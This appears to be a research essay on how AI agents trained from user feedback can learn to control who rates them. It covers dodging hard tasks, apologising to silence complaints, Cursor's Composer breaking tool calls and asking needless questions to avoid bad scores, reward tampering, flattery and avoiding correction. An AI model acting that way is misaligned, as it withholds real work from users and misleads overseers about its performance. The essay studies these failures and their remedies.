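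Counting silence as failure also punishes answers that people liked but did not rate. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) argue more generally that penalising missing rewards can pull an evaluation away from the rewards people would have given. The success of the zero score in Skywork's experiments is only limited support for scoring silence the same way, because an answer cut off by the limit has failed to deliver a result, while a silent user may have got what they wanted.

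With a reward model, every response gets a score, so *p* drops out of the objective, and the agent gains nothing by making all users equally less likely to give feedback. But the scores are based on ratings from users who did give feedback. Wei and colleagues point out that when silence is informative, the mean observed reward generally differs from the true mean, even for the same action in the same situation. In the case of the apologetic assistant, the reward model learns that apologies go with good ratings, because the users who would have rated them badly left no rating.

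More data does not fix the error. Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, analyse a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sometimes sees the payoff. Their example is a website that overrates the articles it recommends because readers who find one irrelevant tend to leave without reacting. They prove that if the learner ignores what drives the missing payoffs, its regret, the total payoff lost by not choosing the best option, can grow linearly. The learner then loses about as much per choice after a million choices as it did early on. This holds even in the milder case where a recorded variable explains the missing payoffs but the learner doesn't use it.

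In one simulation, changing only the coding produced three different habits. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a robot in a grid world to water plants. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but it observed these rewards only if it asked for monitoring, and each request lost it 0.2 points. The best strategy is to ask while learning and then stop.

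When unseen rewards counted as zero, the robot asked to be monitored at every step. When the training program ignored unseen rewards, the robot asked only while watering. When a reward model estimated them, the robot soon stopped asking and watered the plants almost as well as possible. The formulas above don't apply exactly, because the robot learned by estimating the value of each action, not by policy gradient. For instance, they would not predict that the robot should accept a penalty for monitoring on steps where there was nothing to water.

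The reward model did well here because silence carried no information about the reward. Watering a dry plant was worth 1 point whether or not anyone was watching, so the monitored cases were representative of the rest. User ratings used to fit a reward model are representative in this way only if the users who leave them would rate a response much like those who don't.

### What repetition adds

Repeated training can strengthen these incentives, because each update changes the response propensities behind the next round's data.

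Consider an agent that receives 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, and succeeds at 90%, 70% and 30% of them. Their average ratings are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4. Users rate every attempt, the developer drops dodges, and the baseline is the average of all ratings in the latest round. (To keep the arithmetic short, let each round of training go all the way to the behaviour that pays.)

| Round | Tasks attempted | Average recorded rating | Tasks completed |
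|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy, medium, hard | 0.27 | 190 |
| 2 | Easy, medium | 0.60 | 160 |
| 3 | Easy | 0.80 | 90 |

In the first round, only the hard tasks fall below the baseline of 0.27, so the agent learns to dodge them. Their bad ratings then disappear from the average, which rises to 0.60. The medium tasks were well above the old baseline but are below the new one, so the agent learns to dodge those too. The recorded average triples while the number of completed tasks falls by more than half. If the developer had kept the baseline at 0, the process would have stopped at the second row.

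Retraining does not always run away like this. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies prediction models that influence the outcomes they are later trained on. A video platform, for example, predicts how long people will watch each video and features those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. In the simplest version, the outcome is a stable part, such as the video's quality, plus β times the model's own prediction. Plain retraining settles if β is between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, the predictions generally drift further away with every round, unless the developer adds a strong enough penalty on large predictions. Predictions that settle can still be inaccurate. With β at 0.5, they converge on twice the stable part.

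Hardt also allows the deployed model to change how often each kind of case appears in the data. In that analysis, this does no harm if every kind still appears sometimes and the model can fit each kind separately. Selection that depends only on recorded features of a conversation fits this description, but informative silence does not, because it changes the average rating among conversations that look identical in the log. The agent in the table also breaks the condition that every kind still appears. After the second round it attempts only easy tasks, so it gets no new ratings of medium or hard ones that could correct it, and its bad behaviour persists.

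Similar results exist for agents that act over many steps. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier guarantees that retraining would converge assumed that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in its environment. The paper drops this assumption by considering mixtures of policies instead of a single policy. Here too, a stable result is one that retraining leaves unchanged, but it is not necessarily the best one available.

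### What has to be true

The argument works only if the agent can affect *p*. Research on monitored agents makes this assumption explicit. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent's actions can affect whether it sees a reward, either immediately or many steps later, for example when it walks to a button that switches monitoring on. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent can no longer see the rewards, but its task stays the same.

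The incentive disappears if satisfied and dissatisfied users each respond at a fixed rate, whatever the agent does. Let a share *s* of users be satisfied, and let them respond at rate *p*₊ while the others respond at rate *p*₋. Then *u* = *s* *p*₊ and *d* = (1 − *s*) *p*₋, and all four quantities in the table of codings rise with *s*. The recorded average may still be badly wrong, but the agent can improve its score only by satisfying more people. Paid annotators who must rate every item come close to meeting this condition. Users in open conversation with an assistant probably do not, because the tone and length of its answers may affect who responds.

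The behaviour also has to occur during training. If a policy never apologises, the developer has no ratings of apologies to train on. Complete dodges are an exception under dropping. The developer discards them anyway, so they don't have to occur during training and need only some initial probability, though they spread more slowly the smaller it is.

Simulations suggest that random variation in a model's answers can be enough for training to find manipulative behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with no other source of exploration. Within a few rounds, the model learned behaviours that its safety training had discouraged. When a booking tool failed, for example, it sometimes questioned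 whether the user should travel at all instead of admitting the error. The researchers had designed these users to reward such behaviour, so the experiment shows how easily training can find it but doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

Testing a model before training may not reveal the risk. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict when models will start to exploit flaws in their rewards, found that how often a model did this at first did not determine how soon the behaviour became dominant. A model that rarely did it at first could discover the exploit and rapidly use it more. Changing the learning rate, task order or number of sampled answers also shifted the onset, even when training started from the same model. If the behaviour never appears, selection still biases the ratings, but training does not make that bias worse.

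Finally, the developer has to use the selected feedback to shape later versions. This can happen without a policy gradient, since a developer who tests two versions and releases the one with the higher approval rate would choose the apologetic assistant over the ordinary one. If the ratings influence neither training nor the choice of version, a change in who responds can mislead the developer about the assistant, but it doesn't push the assistant's behaviour in any direction.

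## How selecting feedback differs from changing it

An assistant could raise its approval rate without doing better work by apologizing until dissatisfied users stop leaving ratings, persuading those users that its wrong answers were right, or deleting their ratings from the log. The approval rate would look much the same in each case, but the remedies would differ.

### Four things an agent can affect

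Suppose again that an assistant writes a formula for March sales that leaves out the 31st.

| What the agent affects | What it might do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer records a judgement | Apologize for the missing day until the user no longer wants to complain | Ratings from randomly chosen users |
| The judgement itself | Flatter the user, or insist that the total is right | An independent check of the formula |
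| The options put before the judge | Offer a choice between this formula and one that doesn't run at all | A comparison with answers from another source |
| The machinery that stores the judgement | Delete the thumbs-down from the log | A comparison of the log with what users submitted |

Only the behavior in the first row selects feedback. It changes the response propensity *p* but not the rating *y*, while flattery and deception change *y*.

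Selecting feedback and changing it can produce very similar results. In the running example, apologies cut the thumbs-down from 10 to 4 and left the thumbs-up at 8. Suppose an assistant instead convinces 120 of the 200 dissatisfied users that nothing is wrong. If the resulting 920 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied users respond at the old rates, it receives about 9 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down. An assistant that deletes six of the original thumbs-down from the log ends up with 8 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down.

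An audit rating is collected on an interaction that someone other than the agent has picked at random. If everyone in such an audit answered, 80% of the apologetic assistant's users would report being satisfied, which would expose the selection. But 92% of the persuasive assistant's users would also report being satisfied, so the deception would look like a real improvement unless someone checked the formulas.

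*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar distinction for recommender systems, between changing who the users are and changing what they like. A news site that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, or it may make the readers who stay more interested in such articles. Both effects make clicks easier to predict. One action can also have both effects. Flattery, for example, might make a user think better of an answer and make them more willing to press the feedback button.

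Tampering with the feedback machinery is easiest to see in a simulation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D world where an agent is supposed to collect apples, and the distance between two blocks that it can pick up represents its reward. One agent trained on this reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off.

### Influence, incentive and intention

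An agent has *influence* over selection if its behavior affects how likely users are to respond. A developer can test for this without training anything, by randomly assigning users to an apologetic or a plain version of the agent and comparing how often each group responds to answers of the same quality.

The agent has an *incentive* if training rewards that influence. It can have the influence without the incentive. For example, when silence counts as a failure, apologies may still keep dissatisfied users quiet, but training doesn't reward the apologies. A developer could test for an incentive by training copies of one model with two different codings of silence and checking whether apologies become more common under only one.

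Even when an incentive exists, a training method may not respond to it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when this happens, and they built a small test for it. A program predicts two numbers, and the best guess for both is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes that guess worse but makes the other number easier to predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this trick. The researchers then trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned the trick, even though their performance was measured the same way.

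The same method made the audience of a simulated news recommender change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how common the problem is. But a developer who releases whichever version got the best ratings is also selecting among versions, and could reward a habit that training within each version did not.

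An agent has an *intention* if it represents the outcome as a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise treats incentive and intent as separate questions. Training can make a model apologize more often even if it doesn't have the goal of avoiding bad ratings, so an increase in apologies is not evidence that it has that goal.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow if she waters them but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. The researchers applied the test to GPT-4 with a user who said they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told the user to call for help and not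 to treat themselves, but it recommended the aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was already coming. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

To test whether the apologetic assistant is trying to avoid a thumbs-down, the developer could tell it that this user has no way to leave a rating. If it apologizes just as much, avoiding a thumbs-down was probably not its reason. If it stops, that is some evidence that it intended to avoid one, but not conclusive evidence, because the sentence about ratings could have changed its behavior in other ways. For example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

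Models' written reasoning and internal activity provide other evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two models from the line that produced OpenAI's o3, on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models reasoned explicitly about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. The paper also cites work by Anthropic on unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is good evidence that some models represent the grader and act on that representation. However, wanting a good grade is a different goal from wanting to control who grades the model or whether it is graded at all.

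### Ruling out an incentive with a diagram

A causal influence diagram can show whether an incentive is possible. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's decisions as squares, its reward as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward.

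For an assistant that learns from volunteers' ratings, one such path is

what the assistant does → whether the user responds → training score.

An assistant's behaviour can affect both whether a user gives feedback and what the user thinks of the answer. If the developer pays annotators to rate every answer, the assistant can no longer affect whether it gets feedback, so it has no instrumental goal to select feedback. It can still affect what the annotators think of its answers, so flattery may still raise its ratings.

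A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing *may* affect another. For example, if the developer counts silence as failure, the first path remains because losing a thumbs-up would lower the score. But replacing a thumbs-down with silence wouldn't raise the score, which we can tell only from the numbers assigned to each outcome.

Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when an agent improperly influences how people train or update its reward function. In their example, an agent on a grid is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can walk around the user to avoid the correction, or step on squares that change the reward function directly. An agent that simply maximizes reward will make the function reward both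 rocks and diamonds, and collect both.

In this framework, avoiding a correction and altering the stored reward are both tampering with the reward function. Feeding the reward function false information, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over a camera lens, is a separate category. Hiding an error from the user who rates a spreadsheet is similar. Feedback tampering is therefore broader than selection, and a remedy for one form may not work for another. For instance, decoupled approval asks people about an action other than the one the agent took, but this doesn't help if the people who answer are a skewed sample.

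### Choosing whom to learn from

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to aim for while they act. In its example, a child will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so a child who knows this can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

They call such a learning process riggable. Let *h* be everything that happens to the agent, and let *R*(*h*) be the reward function it would have learned by the end, averaged over any remaining uncertainty. A process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected result

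Σ P(*h* | π) *R*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise, it is riggable.

Selecting raters can make a process riggable even when every rating is honest. Suppose half of an assistant's users are financial analysts, whose standards are *R*_A, and half are beginners, whose standards are *R*_B. The assistant can open with jargon or with plain words. After jargon, 9% of analysts and 1% of beginners leave a rating, and after plain words the rates are reversed. If the developer learns from whatever arrives, the expected result is

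- after jargon: 0.9 *R*_A + 0.1 *R*_B
- after plain words: 0.1 *R*_A + 0.9 *R*_B.

The process is riggable because the result depends on the action, even though nobody has changed their mind. If 5% of each group responded to each opening, the result would be 0.5 *R*_A + 0.5 *R*_B for both openings.

Now suppose analysts are easier to please, and the assistant's work is worth 10 by their standards and 1 by beginners' standards. Jargon then has an expected value of 9.1 and plain words 1.9. Even if both groups disliked the jargon enough to take off a point, its expected value would still be 8.1. An agent that plans ahead would choose the opening that both groups like less, because that opening makes the analysts' standards more likely to count. Armstrong and colleagues prove that in an unriggable process, the best policy never accepts a certain loss under every reward function the agent might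 learn.

Their simulations also include an agent that avoids feedback altogether. Both parents would say doctor, which has a reward of 1, while banking would have a reward of 10. If the agent asks neither parent, the learning process treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The agent therefore goes straight to banking, which it values at 4.9 (half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for moving). That is more than it would get by asking, but by the parents' standards its reward is −0.1.

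An agent can also learn the wrong thing from an unriggable process. In another simulation, each parent was equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other, so asking either one led to the same expected result. The agent asked the father because he was closer, although the researchers had made the mother's answer the correct one. It expected a reward of 5.2 but actually earned 2.45. The choice of parent was harmless only when both parents always gave the same answer. Similarly, it doesn't matter which users leave ratings if they would all have given the same ones.

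These agents plan around how they will learn, but a language model in training need not. If a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, the language model gains nothing in that round by affecting the next reward model. The advantage of jargon would matter if the model planned across rounds, or if the developer kept whichever version later scored best. Even if neither happened, the standards could still drift. If analysts happen to like jargon, using it brings in more of their ratings, and training on those ratings rewards more jargon.

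### When the agent supplies the options

In RLHF, the model in training usually writes the answers that people compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how this can distort what the model learns even when every comparison is judged. They first trained a language model to respond differently when a prompt contained the words "can you". A little under half the time, it gave a good answer that kept mentioning AI. Otherwise, it tended to give a bad answer that didn't.

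The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Twenty people judged answers to 1,000 prompts and produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

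The judges correctly preferred the better answers, but they were rarely offered a good answer without the word "AI". A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word itself, and scored the version that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Further training the original model on these preferences raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%.

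Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the word more common only when the word was linked to answer quality. It had no such effect when the researchers built a model whose answers were about equally good with and without the word. When the link was weak, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%.

Skewed preference data was only part of the cause. The researchers also picked answers using four outside reward models, none of which favoured the word, and the word still became more common because the better answers contained it. To isolate the effect of the data, they took two ordinary models whose better answers were not linked to the word and trained them with reward models fitted to the skewed pairs. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These effects are much smaller,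 but they show that the options one model supplies can bias what another learns.

The main limitation is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link into the starting model. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### Hard cases

When a user asks for March sales, an assistant might usefully ask whether they want the figure before or after returns. If 60% of users want it after returns, a neutral question should get that answer 60% of the time, so it doesn't rig what the assistant learns. If the assistant instead asks "After returns, as usual?" and 90% say yes, the leading question has changed the judgement itself. Even a neutral question can select feedback if beginners don't understand it and leave.

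Abandoning a job that seems hopeless is harder to classify, because giving up is often the right decision. If the agent says that it can't finish and the user can rate that decision, the agent still receives feedback. But if the developer drops abandoned jobs from training, quitting selects feedback, whatever the reason for it. To test whether this incentive is causing the agent to quit, the developer could count abandoned jobs as failures and train again. An agent that had been quitting to protect its average score should then quit less. Some useful quitting would probably disappear too, so the developer would also have to check which of the abandoned jobs were really hopeless.

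A shop that asks only contented customers for reviews selects its feedback without changing it. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 customers are contented, and a tenth of them write a good review when asked. Another 10 customers complain without being asked. The shop then has 80 good reviews out of 90, or 89%, although only 80% of its customers are contented. The reviews are all honest, but the average misleads people who read it. The shopkeeper presumably intends this, whereas an assistant could learn to ask for ratings only after a user says thank you without representing anything about its average rating.

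OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify, because the public evidence fits more than one explanation. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. This most naturally means that flattery led people to judge responses more favourably. But flattery may also have changed who left ratings, by making flattered users more likely to press thumbs-up or annoyed users less likely to press thumbs-down. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of users who left ratings or any details of how they differed from those who didn't.

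OpenAI also gave an explanation that depends on neither. It believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That could have made the model more agreeable even if every user had left a rating. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

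The tests before release don't settle the question. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns were favourable. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had asked the testers for their opinions, so their answers depended less on who felt like responding, but they may also have had different tastes from ordinary users. OpenAI relied on the users' signals and released the update.

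To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed ratings from nearly everyone in a random sample of each version's users. If the new model's advantage had vanished in that sample, selection would have been the likely cause. If it had remained, users would have preferred the new answers, but someone would still have had to check whether those answers were good.

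## Avoiding a rating

The clearest public example of a deployed model learning to avoid bad ratings comes from the code editor Cursor. In March 2026, Cursor's developers described training Composer, their model for longer coding tasks, on the reactions of working programmers. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer twice learned during this training to hold back work that might have scored badly.

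### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains Composer on live use because Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer far better than the programmer's behavior. Software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards, which it uses to update the model. Engineers then test the new version, including on the company's own CursorBench, and Cursor releases it to users if the scores haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of text and code.

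Jackson and colleagues don't list everything that goes into the reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. They also track whether those edits stay in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Most users react within an hour of seeing an edit, so several rounds of training fit into a day, and a habit that earns reward can spread quickly.

### Broken tool calls

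When training Composer, Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call. This is a sensible way to clean data if such calls are accidents, but it also removed any bad scores those examples would have earned. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Policy-gradient training can produce this pattern from a few random mistakes. Suppose Composer at first breaks a small share of its calls on both easy and hard tasks. Training makes proper attempts more common on easy tasks, where they mostly score well. On hard tasks, it makes proper attempts less common, so broken calls become more likely. After enough rounds, the model breaks its calls mainly where it would have failed. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did this deliberately, but they give no evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, to distinguish a plan from this simpler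 process.

Pre-release tests might easily miss the habit, because a model that breaks its calls only on tasks it would have failed anyway gets almost the same benchmark score as before.

Cursor's repair, counting broken calls as failures, carries little risk, because a broken call is of no use to anyone.

### Questions instead of edits

The second incident was harder to repair. This time the examples stayed in the training data, but the reward could not penalise code that Composer hadn't written, so Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky.

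Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a well-designed reward would favor questions only up to a point. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the reward never stopped favoring them. They don't describe the quirk, but one possibility is a reward that deducts points for bad edits and gives none for good ones. Any edit that might be wrong would then have a negative expected score, while a question would score zero, so the best policy would be never to edit.

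Composer's editing rate was on course to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but doesn't say what it changed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because real users have work to do and will object, whereas a simulation simply gives a cheating model a higher score. This is convincing when cheating leaves users with bad code, but less so for avoidance, where the model doesn't produce the code that users would complain about. Cursor caught avoidance by tracking how often Composer made edits, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

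### What the test results leave open

Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving some users the retrained model and others the existing one. With the retrained model, edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error, and it is unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

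There are even fewer numbers for the two incidents. Cursor charts the editing rate but doesn't report how often Composer broke its calls or how many of its questions were unnecessary. It also doesn't describe a control, such as a second copy of the model trained on the same data with broken calls counted as failures from the start. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so the account is good evidence that avoidance can arise in live training. But we can't tell from it how common the problem is or how much it harmed users.

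Avoidance could also improve the measures used in the A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, of which 80 are safe and 20 are risky. Users keep 62 of the safe edits and 8 of the risky ones, for a persistence rate of 70%. If the agent instead asks questions in the 20 risky cases, and those questions lead to no edits, users keep 62 of 80, or 77.5%. The rate rises even though users end up with fewer useful edits. Dissatisfied messages may also fall, since a programmer who gives up and writes the code by hand doesn't send one. Cursor's gains may well be real, but a count of completed tasks would be stronger evidence.

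### Rewards that exist unseen

In both incidents, the training system treated a penalty it couldn't observe as no penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes what an agent should do instead. It gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody reprimands the robot, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been home.

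The usual mathematical model of such a robot is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with states of its own (the owner is home or out) and sometimes actions of its own (the robot asks the owner to watch). The monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward for its task, *r*ᴱ, or only a blank. It can also impose a cost for monitoring, *r*ᴹ. The agent should maximise the sum of

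*r*ᴱ + *r*ᴹ

over all steps, with later steps counting slightly less, and the sum includes every *r*ᴱ that the agent never saw. Monitoring affects what the agent knows and may cost it something, but it doesn't affect how bad a spill is.

An agent that reads blanks as zeros can learn to prefer a route that loses points. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask for monitoring without losing points. A round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1, which totals 0. A round trip between A and B earns +2 and −10, which totals −8. If blanks count as zero, the agent asks for monitoring only on the leg that earns +2. It then sees a total of +2 per trip, so it keeps moving between A and B and loses 8 points each time.

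When the researchers dropped the blanks, their agents learned the opposite of what Composer learned. In a small grid with a goal to reach, the agents asked for monitoring at every step, even though each request subtracted 0.2 points. These agents estimate each action's value and choose the action with the highest estimate. If the training program drops blanks, an unmonitored action keeps its starting estimate. That starting value plays much the same role as the baseline in policy-gradient training, because the agent prefers to go unmonitored only if the starting value is higher than what it has learned to expect under monitoring.

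Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show what happens when the starting values are high. An agent stands near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which has a cost. Suppose it starts by valuing each coin at 20 points and the button costs 1. The agent could

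- push the button and then fetch a coin, for 19 points,
- walk to the far coin without pushing the button, for 20 points after a long walk, or
- take the near coin without pushing the button, for 20 points almost at once.

The agent takes the near coin and sees a blank. The blank gives it no reason to lower its estimate, so it makes the same choice every time. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can discover this only by pushing the button at least a few times, which looks wasteful by its own estimates. High starting values normally help an agent explore, because it tries something, finds it disappointing and moves on. Here the agent never sees a disappointing result, so it doesn't move on. The paper's solution is to occasionally send the agent to whatever it has tried least, regardless of the estimated value.

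### When some rewards can never be seen

Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy under three conditions. It must be able to keep returning to every situation, it must be able to see the reward for every action under at least some monitoring conditions, and the monitor must show either the true reward or a blank. The agent fits a reward model to the rewards it sees and uses the model's predictions to fill in the blanks. In their grid environments, this method found the best policy each time, including in one where the agent had to switch off a monitor that carried a penalty on its way to the goal.

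Human ratings can meet all three conditions and still mislead the agent if, for the same action, good ratings go missing more often than bad ones. The guarantee therefore also requires that the chance of a rating going missing not depend on the reward it would have given.

When some rewards stay hidden forever, several reward functions may fit everything the agent could ever observe. The problem is *solvable* if one policy is best under all of them and *unsolvable* otherwise. In the extreme case, the problem is *hopeless*, meaning that any policy might be the best one, as when the agent never sees a reward.

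An agent facing an unsolvable problem can still be cautious. In an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can't see which, even after going left. The cautious agent tries to find out, and after enough failed attempts, it assumes that left leads to a snake and takes the gold. Formally, it follows the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. Under this rule, Composer would get the worst possible score for a broken call, which is close to what Cursor did.

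Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested a form of caution in the simulated robot that waters plants. They first monitored only the left half of the room. The problem was formally unsolvable because nothing the robot saw could prove that plants on the right also needed water, but its reward model generalised from the left half to the right, and the robot watered plants in both. They then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the robot a point, but it never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

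In a later version, the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the other half also contained species the robot had never met. The researchers trained 500 reward models on the same monitored data. They then trained a cautious robot, at each step drawing ten of the models and improving the robot's policy against the most pessimistic one. The cautious robot watered the most tempting new species about 80% less than a robot that used a single reward model, and it watered ordinary plants in the unmonitored half 16% more. It would have been just as reluctant to water the new species if they had needed water.

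### Refused loans and untested patients

Banks have long faced a similar problem, because they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid the loan. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback, or apple tasting, since the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses the standard version, in which a learner sees the right answer only when it predicts "yes".

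Selective labels are outcomes that are visible only for some people because of an earlier decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released, which is what a risk-assessment tool has to predict. A closely related problem in medicine has an older name, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so the results can make a cheaper test look more or less accurate than it is.

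A bank that lends to someone who doesn't repay loses money and can correct its model, but it never finds out when it has turned away someone who would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far retraining can go wrong as a result. Its example amounts to a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and one in ten to another, and the lender's very simple model can raise its estimate for the small group only by lowering it for the large one. If the lender could see every outcome, retraining would make the two estimates equal and it would accept everyone. But if the first version of the model rates the small group slightly higher, the lender accepts only that group, sees that everyone in it repays, and retrains the model to rate that group as high as it can. The lender keeps rejecting the other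 90% of applicants, and retraining doesn't correct this because it never sees that they would have repaid.

Dropping the hidden cases can also shrink an operation step by step. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies decision-makers who see the true demand only when it doesn't exceed what they planned for. For example, suppose a bakery's customers want 60, 100 or 140 loaves, each on a third of days, so average demand is 100. The baker makes 100 loaves and sells out on the busiest days, without learning how many more would have sold. If the baker leaves those days out, average demand appears to be 80. After a period of baking 80, only the quietest days remain in the average, and the baker cuts production to 60.

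In these examples nobody gains from the missing data, whereas Composer's training rewarded the model for creating gaps in the data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a case closer to Composer's. A lender might have to show that its decisions are equally accurate for two groups, but it can check this only among people it accepted. A system trained to reduce the measured difference in accuracy can learn to choose whom to accept so that the difference looks small, even though it remains among all applicants.

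### When holding back is right

A coding assistant should sometimes suggest nothing. Tab, the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues point out that even a perfect model sometimes couldn't know what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot used a separate filter, which in 2022 hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, showing nothing earns 0. The reward used in practice also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

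That zero doesn't push Tab towards permanent silence, as Composer's reward pushed it towards questions, because Tab gives up a possible 0.75 whenever it shows nothing. A suggestion pays once its chance of acceptance *p* passes 25%. Now suppose Cursor used this simplified reward but discouraged silence by deducting a penalty *c* each time Tab showed nothing. Tab would then gain from showing a suggestion whenever

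*p* − 0.25 > −*c*, or *p* > 0.25 − *c*.

With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold falls to 15%. With a penalty of 0.25, the same as for a rejection, Tab would show every suggestion with any chance of acceptance. The rule that fixed Composer's broken calls would therefore make Tab show users many bad suggestions.

Tab still gets one-sided feedback. If it underestimates how often programmers would accept its suggestions in an unusual language, it shows fewer of them and gets less feedback to correct the estimate. The randomness in its choices helps only while it still shows some suggestions. Developers also have to decide when a shown suggestion counts as rejected. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Tab's training that records a rejection if the user doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. It would therefore record a rejection even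 if a programmer studied a long suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepted it.

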